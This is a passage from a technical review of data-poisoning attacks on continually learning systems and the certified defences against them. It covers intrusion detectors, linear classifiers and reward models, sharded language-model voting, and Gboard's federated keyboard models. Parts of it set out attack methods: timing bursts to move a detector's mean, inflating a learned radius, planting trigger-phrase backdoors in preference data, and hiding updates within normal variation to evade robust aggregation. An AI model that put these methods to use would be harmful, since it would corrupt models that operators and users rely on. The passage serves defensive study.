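which equals [ν/(1−ν) + α]/(1−α). The α in the numerator covers the worst case, in which all the rejected requests lay a full radius away on the side opposite the attack. The 1−α in the denominator reflects the smaller number of honest requests still pulling the mean back. At ν = 0.05 and α = 1%, the ceiling is about 0.063 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts everything. The proof also needs the honest data to be symmetric along the attack direction, so that a reset never helps the attacker.

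To choose α, Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack with the attacker's share varied up to about 25% and recorded the highest false-alarm rate over 10,000 steps and ten runs. They chose 0.5%, judging it high enough not to disrupt normal operation. They estimated the rate from 500 held-out honest requests, so a single false alarm counted as 0.2%. The 0.5% limit lowers the attacker's share at which, by the formula, the WebAdmin exploit provably cannot succeed from 5.5% to 5.0%.

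In a space with many dimensions, false alarms are a rather insensitive sign of an attack. An honest request might lie 0.98 radii from the original mean, at right angles to the attack. After the mean moves 0.18 radii, the request is √(0.98² + 0.18²), or about 0.996 radii, away from it, and the detector still accepts it. If most honest traffic varies in such directions, the mean can move far enough to admit the WebDAV exploit with hardly any new false alarms. The limit mainly keeps the share formula valid, and an operator still has to keep the attacker's share down by other means.

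If a detector stops learning after too many false alarms, an attacker could also trigger false alarms to stop it from learning. Kloft and Laskov leave out attacks that try to cause false alarms. If the operator counted every unexplained alarm as false, junk requests would be enough. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a separate set of requests known to be honest prevents this particular attack, but the operator has to keep that set up to date.

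### When honest traffic changes

Kloft and Laskov justify a finite memory on the grounds that network traffic changes, for example with the time of day. But their theorems for a limited attacker assume that honest requests come from a fixed distribution whose mean is the detector's starting point. If that were true, the operator could train the detector once and switch learning off.

The experiments don't test this assumption either, because Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests at random from a fixed pool, which removed any daily pattern or trend in the ten days of traffic. The predicted and observed critical shares matched closely, which shows that the formula works for real requests and exploits when the honest mean doesn't change.

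The ceiling moves when the honest mean moves. Suppose a redesign of the website shifts honest traffic by 0.13 radii toward the WebDAV exploit. An attacker with a 5% share can add 0.053, for a total of 0.183, which is enough for the detector to accept the exploit. Without the redesign, the attacker would have needed a share of about 15%. The formula still correctly describes the attacker's contribution, but whether the exploit gets through now also depends on the shift in honest traffic.

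Larger changes cause a different problem. If a new page produces requests outside the sphere, the detector rejects them all and never learns that they are normal. Maggi, Robertson and colleagues, in *Protecting a Moving Target*, describe the practical result, which is that detectors of this kind raise false alarms whenever the web application changes, and a security officer has to look into them. The false-alarm limit makes this worse. It treats the change as an attack, restores a state that describes the old website and stops the learning that might have corrected it. Raising α avoids the interruption but loosens the ceiling, and at α = 10% an attacker with a 5% share could already reach 0.17 radii. (As the previous section showed, no rule that uses only the traffic can separate an attack from an honest change that it imitates.)

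### Cheap requests and bursts

The operator can use the ceiling only with a reliable upper limit on ν. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a highly visible site, producing 5% to 20% of the traffic would be too expensive for most attackers. Their own server was much smaller. It received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could reach 5.5% by adding roughly 850, or one every 100 seconds. Even the 15.2% for the WebDAV exploit would take only about 2,600 requests a day, which a single computer can send easily. (Estimating the share is harder still when one person can pose as many, a problem that comes up again with keyboard models.)

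The theorem assumes that poisoned requests arrive at random among honest ones, but an attacker can send them all at once. At 14,500 requests a day, a memory of 1,000 requests covers about 100 minutes. If the attacker sends 180 poisoned requests within a minute, only about ten honest ones arrive in between, and the mean moves by almost 0.18 radii. The attacker then needs to send a few more poisoned requests, immediately followed by the exploit. These requests make up little more than 1% of the day's traffic, far below the critical share of 15.2%.

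A daily limit on each sender's traffic would not prevent this unless it were very low. The limit on ν has to hold within every stretch of traffic about as long as the detector's memory. The memory length therefore also affects how far a burst can move the mean, which the ceiling formula does not show. With n = 100,000, the same burst would move the mean by only 0.0018 radii.

Kloft and Laskov propose storing new traffic, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. Storing traffic this way could also help against the burst. If the operator shuffled each day's requests before training, the burst would be spread over the whole day. The expected displacement would then stay below about 0.013 radii, and the attacker would gain nothing by sending the exploit immediately after the burst, because the detector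 would not yet have learned from it. However, the detector would always be up to a day behind current traffic.

### A clean start and a fixed radius

The analysis also assumes that the detector's initial data contain no attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that studies of online poisoning don't fully cover contamination of the normal data used to build the initial model. For the plain average-out detector, such contamination has only a temporary effect, because the influence of the initial mean fades as new requests arrive. It is more serious with the false-alarm limit, because if the safe state already contains the attacker's displacement, every reset restores it.

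Kloft and Laskov discuss one possible remedy, a method by Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues that builds many small models from earlier portions of the traffic and uses them to screen new training data. An attacker who knows these models can look for requests that all of them accept, so the screening limits the attacker's options but doesn't eliminate them.

The assumption that every accepted point lies within the radius is much safer than the others, because the detector enforces it, but it requires a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov warn that if a detector learned its radius, an attacker could poison that too. For example, suppose the detector sets the radius r to twice the average distance of its data from the mean, and honest data give r = 1. An attacker who places points on opposite edges of the sphere raises the average distance without moving the mean. If the attacker supplies a share ν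 of the data, the radius settles at (1−ν)/(1−2ν), which is only 1.06 at ν = 5% but 1.75 at 30%. At 50%, the radius grows without limit.

The radius works well partly because the detector's parameters are an average of its data. Limiting how far a request can be from the mean also limits how far it can move the mean. A neural network has no such guarantee, since an ordinary-looking input can produce a large update. Clipping the update would restore the limit on each step, but the ceiling of ν/(1−ν) also depends on every honest request pulling the mean back in all directions. In directions where a network's honest data exert almost no pull, the displacement can keep growing, as in the earlier example without leakage.

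## Linear classifiers and reward models with a certified worst case

The best attack on the intrusion detector is easy to work out because every poisoned request can move the mean by the same amount. But the amount an example moves a classifier depends on the classifier's current parameters, so an attacker gains by planning ahead. Researchers first found ways to compute good attacks on such learners, and later found a limit on what any attack can achieve.

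### Poisoning as a control problem

A linear classifier multiplies each number that describes an input by a parameter, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, attacked classifiers that update these parameters by gradient descent after each example. Their attacker knows the whole stream of examples in advance and can change a limited number of them, within a fixed range of values. The attacker chooses the changes by computing how a small change to one example would affect every later update.

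The best time to attack depended on the step size. With a constant or slowly falling step size, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream, since the early examples had lost some of their influence. When the step size fell in proportion to 1/t, attacks concentrated on the start, because the hundredth example then has only a hundredth of the first one's step size. This schedule therefore protects a learner only against attackers who arrive late, and Wang and Chaudhuri found the learners that used it the most vulnerable, probably because they depend heavily on a few early examples.

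*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the future data. At each step, the attacker sees the current parameters and the next datapoint, and can replace that datapoint to steer the parameters toward a chosen target. The attacker tries to minimize the total of two penalties over time, one that grows with the size of each change and one for the distance between the parameters and the target. To do this, the attacker estimates from past data what will probably arrive next, plans a sequence of changes, makes only the first and then plans again. Engineers use the same method, model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

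In a toy example, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of data, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, with later steps counting for less, an attacker who did nothing had a total loss of 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised the loss at each step separately, reduced this to 3,372. The planner reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as an attacker who knew all the future data (1,256). The greedy attacker's changes were too slight to overcome the honest data. The planner accepted high losses from large changes early on, and could then hold the estimates in place with little further loss.

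Keeping future data secret is therefore a poor defence. On ten real datasets, the planner matched the all-knowing attacker in all seven cases where it had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead. However, this attacker can alter every datapoint. The experiments show how an attacker can best use their effort, but not how much someone who controls only a small share of the data can achieve.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) shows that how much damage an attacker can do to an online learner depends on the task. The attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. If each input is +1 or −1 and the label is its sign, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. In a second task, there are 10,000 input directions and each honest example concerns only one of them. The attacker can then,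 with probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples, because a single poisoned input can push the model in all 10,000 directions at once, while honest data correct any one direction only about once in 10,000 examples.

Both tasks limit the length of the inputs, which is a weak defence on its own. An attacker who can add examples at the end of the stream can bring the classifier within a distance δ of any target, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The best filter that Wang and colleagues tested limits how far an input can be from its class average, measured along the line between the two class averages. It needs clean data to compute those averages, much as the intrusion detector needs a clean start.

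A filter that stops the known attacks may still fail against a stronger attack. The exact worst case can be hard to find even for simple models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that computing exactly how much poisoning a linear classifier's prediction can withstand is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper computes a lower and an upper bound on that amount instead.

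### A bound on every strategy

Bose and colleagues bound the most harm an attacker can do by watching the model and reacting to it. They treat the model's parameters θ as the state of a system and the poisoned datapoints as the attacker's actions. The attacker controls a share ν of the data and wants to maximise the long-run average of a harm ℓ(θ), such as prediction error.

Their Theorem 1 starts from a test function V, which assigns a number to every possible setting of the parameters. For any choice of V,

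average harm ≤ max over θ and z of { E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) + ℓ(θ) }

Here θ ranges over all the values the parameters can take, and z over all the datapoints the attacker may send. The parameters after the next update are θ′. E averages over whether that update uses z or an honest datapoint, and over which honest datapoint arrives.

If c is the right-hand side, the harm at each step is at most c plus the expected fall in V. An attacker can do more harm than c in one step only by using up V that earlier steps built up. Summing the inequality over T steps cancels every value of V except the first and the last, so the average harm is at most c + [V(first) − E V(last)]/T. The second term vanishes as T grows if V stays bounded. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses z, so it covers attackers who plan ahead, act greedily or change tactics.

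The function V resembles the Lyapunov function, also called V, in the stability proof for the adaptive controller. That function had to fall at every step, but this one may rise by at most c minus the current harm.

Every V gives a valid limit, but a poorly chosen V gives a very loose one. Under a technical condition, the best V gives the exact worst case. Nobody can search through all functions, so Bose and colleagues search only quadratic ones. In the two problems they study, a computer can find the best quadratic V efficiently.

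### Estimating an average

In the first problem, the learner estimates the mean of its data with the running average θ′ = (1−η)θ + ηz, and the harm is the squared distance from the honest mean. Suppose there is one parameter, the honest mean is 0, and honest data have variance r. With V(θ) = aθ², the expected value after the next update is

E[V(θ′)] = a·[(1−η)²θ² + 2ν(1−η)η·θz + η²(νz² + (1−ν)r)]

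The worst z is as large as the rules allow and has the same sign as θ. With η = 0.01, r = 1, ν = 0.05 and values of z up to 4, as in the earlier example of a fixed offset, the best choice of a is about 87 and the certificate is 0.056. An attacker who always sends 4, without looking at the model, causes an average squared error of 0.049. An attacker who watches the model and reacts can therefore raise this error by at most about 15%. As the step size shrinks, the certificate approaches 0.04, which is the squared bias (νB)² of the forgetting filter.

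The theorem limits how far the attacker's values can be from the honest mean, which the operator doesn't know and is trying to estimate. In practice, the operator would have to accept values from a fixed range wide enough to cover all plausible means, which raises the certificate. A range centred on the current estimate would move with the attack, as the intrusion detector's does.

As a defence for this problem, Bose and colleagues propose adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the learner's parameters at each update. A search chooses the noise's covariance matrix S to minimise the error without an attack plus a multiple of the certificate. In the printed formulas, however, more noise raises both. The formula for the error without an attack is η²·Tr(S). The certificate contains the term η²·Tr(AS), where A is the matrix of the quadratic V. The theorem's conditions require A to be positive definite,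 so the search should choose no noise. In the one-parameter example, noise with S = 1 raises the certificate from 0.056 to 0.064.

The paper doesn't explain this. Its experiment with 20-dimensional data showed the opposite: noise chosen by the search greatly reduced the error under attack. The noise can't have helped by hiding the parameters, because this attacker sees them after the learner has added it. One of the theorem's conditions seems to contain a wrong sign, since no V can satisfy it as printed, but correcting the sign doesn't change the noise term. The benefit in the experiment may be real, but the certificate doesn't account for it.

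### A classifier with a limit on its parameters

The second problem is a linear classifier with two classes. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result z, with a length of at most 1. The classifier is right when θ·z is positive. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − θ·z), also penalises correct answers that are too close to zero. With a regularisation term of strength σ, the update is

θ′ = (1 − ση)·θ + η·z if θ·z ≤ 1, and (1 − ση)·θ otherwise

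The factor 1 − ση is leakage, which shrinks θ towards zero at each update. If the length of θ starts at or below 1/σ, it never exceeds 1/σ, whatever the data, because the length after an update is at most (1 − ση)/σ + η = 1/σ. The search in the theorem is therefore over a bounded set of parameters, without any projection.

At σ = 0.01, the limit on the length of θ is 100, so the hinge loss on an input of length 1 could reach 101. This limit alone is almost useless, because a classifier with all its parameters at zero has a loss of 1. A smaller limit holds because an example adds to the parameters only if θ·z is at most 1. Each update therefore raises the squared length of θ by at most about 2η, while leakage removes about 2ση times the squared length. These effects balance at a length of about 1/√σ, or 10. Searching this smaller set could only tighten the certificate.

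An attacker with a small share can do less than that, even in a direction where no honest data counteract the attack. If leakage were the only limit, an attacker with a 5% share could reach a displacement of ν/σ = 5 in that direction. But the learner does not update on examples once θ·z exceeds 1, so the attacker has to send weaker inputs as the displacement grows, and the displacement settles at about √(ν/σ) = 2.2. That is still enough to change the classifier's answers to many inputs in that direction.

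To compute a certificate for the whole problem, Bose and colleagues make further approximations. For instance, an honest example either triggers an update or does not, but they represent this with a number between 0 and 1. Each approximation can only raise the limit, so it stays valid but becomes looser.

### Tests on images and ratings

Bose and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of image classes from three standard collections, such as handwritten 1s and 7s. A fixed, pretrained neural network converted each image into a list of numbers. The researchers reduced each list to 30 numbers and added a constant. The classifier learned only the weights on these inputs. They chose η and σ using other pairs, such as 4s and 9s, to keep both the ordinary loss and the certificate low.

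The attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data and wanted to raise the loss on ordinary images. Two of the three attacks used the current parameters to find a damaging datapoint, and the third flipped the label of an existing one. The certificate was always above the loss that the best attack achieved. The true worst case lies between the two, but the paper plots the gap without giving numbers for it. The attacks optimize only one step ahead, like the greedy attacker in the toy example, so an attacker that plans further ahead might close part of the gap.

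They also tested a linear reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers use reward models to train chat models. The data came from HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A fixed language model, BERT, again converted the text into numbers. Some choices of η and σ gave high certificates, and attacks on those models did heavy damage. Better choices lowered the certificate considerably, so the certificate can help an operator choose settings before any attack.

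This is a crude reward model, though. The method rescales the ratings to between −1 and 1 and multiplies each input by its rating. A rating of 2 becomes 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A rating of 3 pushes the predicted reward up until it reaches 2, while a rating of 4 stops pushing at 1. The certificate also bounds only the reward model's loss, so a chat model trained on the reward model's predictions could still find answers that it wrongly scores highly.

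### What an operator has to know

The certificate covers linear models whose inputs come from a fixed network. If that network also learned from users, the update would no longer have the simple form the calculation needs. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work and suggest that AI systems could help find suitable test functions, as they already have for other dynamical systems.

It also assumes, like the intrusion detector's ceiling of ν/(1−ν), that honest data always come from the same distribution. In principle, the theorem could take the worst case over several honest distributions, but it would then count honest change as harm. In the one-parameter example, if the honest mean can move by up to 0.5 in either direction and harm is measured from its original value, the certificate for small step sizes rises from 0.04 to (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.5)² ≈ 0.46. Most of that increase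 comes from the learner correctly following honest users.

Finally, the operator has to supply ν, and a certificate for 5% does not cover an attacker with 10%. The image tests also measured the loss over all ordinary images. An attacker who targets one rare subject has less honest data to outweigh, so the operator would need to compute a separate certificate for that subject. The theorem allows this, but the operator has to guess which subjects an attacker might choose.

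### Certificates for generated text

Other methods certify neural networks, usually against someone who poisons a dataset once before training begins. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a limit on the effect of such poisoning that is always valid but may be too loose to certify a model that is robust. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one language model on each. The models then vote on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the winner is added to the text. This method avoids analysing the training itself.

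The attacker knows everything about the data and the training, and can change up to k examples in any way. Each changed example affects only one shard, and the certificate covers the worst case, in which the attacker then controls that shard's vote completely. Moving one vote from the leading token to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so k changes can't alter the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1. This holds for any kind of model, because the changed examples can't affect the other shards' votes.

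Ghitu and Wicker certify stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Suppose 20 models give 10 votes to one token, 8 to another and 2 to a harmful one. A single changed example could tie the first two, so the result isn't stable. But the attacker needs at least five changes to bring the harmful token level with the leader. For a longer text, the certificate is the smallest of its tokens' values, each computed assuming the earlier tokens are already in place.

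The largest test used a model that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and trained one model on each by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models call a different valid tool. The models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before training, so many of the certified choices were wrong. Generating a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove the delay.

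That 0.5% is close to the most this method can certify with shards of 100 examples. An attacker who controls half of the shards can change any result, and can control a shard by corrupting one example in it. The method can therefore certify an attacker's share of at most 1/(2 × shard size). To certify results against an attacker who controls 5% of the examples, the operator would need shards of 10 examples or fewer, which is very little to learn from.

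For preference tuning, which makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, they used only 20 shards, so the guarantee could never cover more than about ten changed examples. They tested three language models with one to four billion parameters. With a simple vote, one changed example provably couldn't alter the first token of 86% to 95% of responses. With nine changed examples, the share fell to between 10% and 46%. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised that share to between 42% and 62%, but the certified part of the response was still only about one token long on average.

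Validity was easier to certify. With one changed example, the models provably couldn't continue a chosen unsafe response for its first 20 to 25 tokens on average. With nine changed examples, the average fell to 8 or 9 tokens. The guarantees become stronger if the attacker must use the same set of changes for 100 prompts. However, the printed formula for that case computes the largest fraction of prompts that an attack can change, while the accompanying theorem treats the result as the fraction that stays safe.

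The voting models also resisted a real attack far beyond the certified range. The attacker altered 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen person, company or topic. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% against the vote. But every shard contained poisoned data, and the improvement may come partly from shorter training, since each of the 20 models had only 250 steps in which to learn the trigger, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

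Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference tuning, from experiments that don't compare the two directly. They tested supervised fine-tuning on choosing a tool, with 500 shards, and preference tuning on open conversation, with 20. Models agree more easily on one of 150 tools than on the wording of a conversation, and 500 shards allow a much larger certificate than 20. A fair comparison would train the same models on the same task with the same number of shards.

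When a model keeps learning, the limit of k applies to all the data the current version has learned from. Suppose the operator continues training the 500 tool-calling models at each release, and each time an attacker places 50 poisoned examples in 50 shards that were previously clean. After five releases, half of the models have learned from poisoned data, and the guarantee no longer holds. By contrast, the certificate for reacting attackers holds indefinitely if their share stays fixed. The operator could restart the count by retraining every model from a trusted version on recent data only, but the models would lose what they had learned from older data. Sending all of an account's data to the same shard would also help, because k would then count accounts instead of examples.

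## Keyboard models trained with a limit on each user's influence

Ghitu and Wicker limit the influence of each training example by splitting the data among hundreds of models. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models that learn from what people type and suggest the next word. Google trains each as a single model and limits the influence of each user rather than each example. The limit is meant to protect privacy, but it also limits how much a user can poison the model.

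### How the keyboard learns

The method is called federated learning. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* dates its proof of concept to 2017 and its formal privacy guarantees to 2022. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of the models, each for one language and region. The models have about 2 to 6 million parameters and were first trained on public web pages.

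After that, training proceeds in rounds. In each round, at least 6,500 phones download the current model, and each trains its copy on its own user's typing. The resulting change in the parameters is the phone's update, Δ. If the update is longer than a limit C, the phone shortens it to length C:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C/|Δ|)

The server sums the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise, divides by the number of phones m, and updates the model with the result. The noise has a standard deviation of 7C per parameter, and the algorithm correlates it between rounds so that much of it later cancels. For the British English model, C was about 5.

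Clipping and noise together provide differential privacy, which limits how much one user's data can change the probability of any training outcome. Google reports the strength of this guarantee as ρ, the parameter of a version called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. For the next-word models, ρ ranged from 0.25 for a US English model to 1.86 for European Portuguese. The Portuguese model drew on only about 830,000 phones, so each phone took part more often.

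*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system. Phones encrypt their training data and upload them once. The server then runs all the training rounds inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. The operator can't see inside them, and outsiders can check the code they run. An English model trained this way had a ρ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the model then in use. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with either model.

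Neither system keeps updating a model after its release. Google trains each model for hundreds or thousands of rounds, tests the result and releases the final version. In the newer system, data that arrive after training starts can't enter that run. An attacker must therefore choose the data before the first round, which makes it harder to react than in the older system, where an attacker's phone receives the current model whenever it takes part.

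### From one round to a thousand

Suppose k of the m phones in a round are hostile. Each clipped update has a length of at most C, so the hostile phones contribute at most kC/m to the average. If 65 of 6,500 phones are hostile, they can move the model by at most 1% of C in that round. The bound kC/m is the bias νB of the forgetting filter, with C as the largest offset. Because the limit applies to the update itself, it holds for a neural network and for any text the attacker types.

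As in the drifting controllers, the pushes can still add up in directions that honest data do not correct. One such direction might be the keyboard's choice of word after a product name that hardly anyone types. After 1,000 rounds with 65 hostile phones in each, the displacement in such a direction could reach 10C. If honest updates instead removed 1% of the displacement per round, it would settle at C. These figures leave out the server's step size and momentum, which scale honest and hostile updates alike.

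The noise doesn't prevent this. Its standard deviation in any one direction is 7C/6,500, or about 0.001C per round, and the 65 phones move the model nine times that far. Over 1,000 rounds, independent noise would add up to about 0.034C, and Google's correlated noise adds up to less.

Limiting how often each phone takes part is more useful. A phone that takes part p times can contribute at most pC/m over the whole run. In one English-language run by Daly and colleagues, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, so 1,000 hostile phones could have contributed at most 0.46C. An attacker would have needed more than 108,000 phones, out of 11.8 million, to fill 65 places in every round.

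### Clipping on the attacker's phone

In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, each phone clips its own update and runs the timer that limits how often it takes part. Their privacy guarantee applies to "well-behaved clients", meaning phones that follow these rules, and they note that a misbehaving phone doesn't weaken anyone else's privacy. Protection against poisoning, however, has to limit misbehaving phones, and a phone running altered software could skip the clipping.

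The server could clip each update again on arrival, but only if it can see individual updates. Google trained two of the models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. Each number in that sum needs a range wide enough for the combined updates of all the phones. Without a separate check on the length of each update, a single hostile phone could send values that fill the whole range, and the limit of kC/m would no longer hold.

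The newer system removes this weakness by computing and clipping the updates on the server, so an attacker can upload false text but not an arbitrary update. According to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), arbitrary hostile updates damage a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data do.

The attacker must also be unable to change C. Xu and colleagues tested a method that sets C to the median length of the updates. Each phone reports whether its update was shorter than the current C. If a fraction ν of the phones are hostile and always report that theirs was longer, C rises until a fraction 0.5/(1−ν) of the honest updates are shorter. C then settles at the 51st percentile of honest update lengths when ν = 1% and at the 71st when ν = 30%. At 50% it grows without limit, like the learned radius of the intrusion detector. Google fixed C in advance for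 the final models.

### Privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy is often written with two numbers, ε and δ. For any outcome S of the training,

P(S with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(S without them) + δ

Let S be the outcome that the released model suggests an attacker's slogan after a certain phrase. The formula limits how much one attacker can raise the probability of S, whatever they send, as long as the system enforces the clipping and participation limits on them.

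Gaussian noise can be pictured as spreading the possible outcomes of training over a bell curve, which one user can shift by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations, or 0.71 at ρ = 0.25. Ten users working together can shift it ten times as far, by up to 7.1 standard deviations. Because ρ is proportional to the square of the shift, k users have a combined value of k²ρ, which is 25 for ten users.

The table applies this to an outcome that would have a probability of one in a million if the hostile phones sent nothing.

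| Hostile phones | Combined ρ, from 0.25 | Highest possible probability | Combined ρ, from 1.86 | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 1.86 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04% | 7.44 | 19% |
| 5 | 6.25 | 11% | 46.5 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 25 | 99% | 186 | over 99.9% |

Even Google's strongest 2023 guarantee provides almost no protection against ten phones, although those phones can move the average by at most 0.0015C per round. The two limits differ so much because ρ has to cover every possible outcome, including parameter shifts too small for anyone to notice in the suggestions. The per-round limit doesn't show which shifts people would notice. The newer system's lower ρ helps only modestly because, under the k² rule, cutting ρ to a third lets the same guarantee cover about 1.7 times as many phones.

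### Tests of privacy as a defence

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a limit of this kind for individual training examples. They measure an attack by a loss that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. If δ = 0 and the loss can't be negative, changing k examples can't reduce the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, changing ten examples leaves at least about 37% of the loss, but the bound allows a hundred changes to remove almost all of it.

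Their experiments followed the same pattern. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points had little effect, and the attacks became stronger as the number rose from 20 to 100. On a dataset of 1,598 wines with ε = 1, changing 100 entries pushed the predicted quality of a very poor wine towards the top of the scale. The attacks never did as much damage as the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the theorem overstates the possible damage or their attacks were too weak.

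*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to whole users, assuming that a trusted server does the clipping. It also proves, for individual predictions, that one hostile user cannot change the top answer if the model's average confidence in it is more than e^(2ε) times that in the runner-up, plus a small term for δ. Google converts its ρ of 0.25 to ε = 4.49, so the top word would need to be about 8,000 times as likely as the runner-up.

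The bell-curve picture gives a tighter certificate. With average confidences of 90% and 5%, the top word is provably safe from two hostile phones, but not from three. However, these averages are over all the models the random noise might have produced, and users receive only one.

Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy always raised the certified minimum cost of an attack, but too much noise made the model less confident and reduced the number of hostile users it could provably withstand. Noise can also hide an attack. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when each participant adds their own noise, hostile participants could disguise their updates as noisy ones and evade six leading defences.

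### Small pushes within normal variation

Many proposed defences replace the average with a rule that ignores unusual updates. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that defeats these defences. The hostile participants estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from their own honest training, then all report the same value slightly to one side of the mean.

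The shift has to be small enough that some honest values lie further out. In their example with 50 participants, 24 of them hostile, the attacker needs two honest values beyond the false one to make it the median. A shift of 1.75 standard deviations is small enough, because about 4% of normally distributed values lie further out on that side. The false value doesn't look unusual in that round, but the attacker repeats it in every round.

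Baruch and colleagues tested a smaller shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, with 20% of the participants hostile. Plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy, the trimmed mean lost 45%, and Krum lost 66%. Averaging did best because the honest majority's values diluted the false ones, whereas Krum could select a hostile update and discard all the others.

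Baruch and colleagues rule out plain averaging as a defence because it has no protection against a single enormous update. Clipping limits the size of each update, and averaging still dilutes it among the others. A clipped average like Gboard's is therefore a better choice than their results for plain averaging might suggest, although they didn't test one.

### Averaging over past updates

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that such attacks can defeat any rule that treats the updates in each round as an unlabelled pile. For every such rule there is a learning problem on which the final error stays at or above a constant times

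ν × (variance of honest updates) / (curvature of the loss)

however many rounds the training runs. The curvature measures how strongly honest data pull the parameters back, so the error has no upper limit as that pull goes to zero. The rule fails because hostile values hidden in the honest noise can make one problem look like another with a different correct answer.

The remedy is to track each participant's updates across rounds. Each participant sends a running average of their updates, computed with exponential forgetting. Suppose honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a hostile participant always adds 1 to theirs. In a single round, that offset is within normal variation. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the honest averages falls to about 0.07 while the offset remains 1, so it stands out.

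The server then limits each average's distance from the previous round's result to at most τ. When the honest participants' averages vary less, τ can be smaller, which also lowers the attacker's maximum contribution, ντ. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the training converges if ν is at most 10% and the same participants are hostile throughout. On CIFAR10 with 25 participants, the training came close to the accuracy it reached without an attack, even against the method of Baruch and colleagues.

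This remedy would help Gboard very little. Its phones took part at most two to eight times in the 2023 runs, and averaging eight updates reduces the noise only by a factor of 2.8. Secure aggregation would also hide each phone's history of updates from the server. The proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, but people write differently. An honest user who writes in a regional dialect would also send updates that consistently point away from the average.

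Rules that look for a typical update can exclude such people even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with half of the examples in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. When they combined updates using the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes. A keyboard model trained this way might never learn words that only a minority uses.

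### Fake accounts and the attacker's share

Limiting each account's influence limits each person's influence only if accounts are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues state Google's guarantee per device, and it is weaker for someone who owns several. In the table above, one person with ten phones counts as ten attackers. Fake accounts also defeat the memory-based defence, because each new identity has no history. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm can reduce the error below their lower limit if the hostile participants can change every round. They suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, but many people would refuse to register to use a keyboard.

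The number of phones an attacker needs depends on how many phones use the language. By Google's estimates, 1% of the phones would be about 130,000 for US English and 8,300 for European Portuguese. An attacker could also gain more influence per phone by keeping the phones available more of the time. In an older Japanese run that Daly and colleagues analyse, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and the server was more likely to select those available often or at unpopular hours. An attacker who kept 85,000 phones plugged in and connected all day might have made up 1% of the contributors. The newer system used all of its 17.8 million uploads about equally, so the same share would take 178,000.

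The operator can't estimate ν by looking for suspicious text, because the system is designed to hide what each person typed. It could instead divide an attacker's largest plausible budget by the price of an account. If each account requires a real phone costing $50, 178,000 accounts cost about $9 million. If software can imitate a phone for 10 cents, they cost less than $18,000. An attacker who infects honest users' phones needs no new accounts, and in that case neither price gives a reliable upper limit on ν.

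## Image classifiers and chat models that adapt while in use

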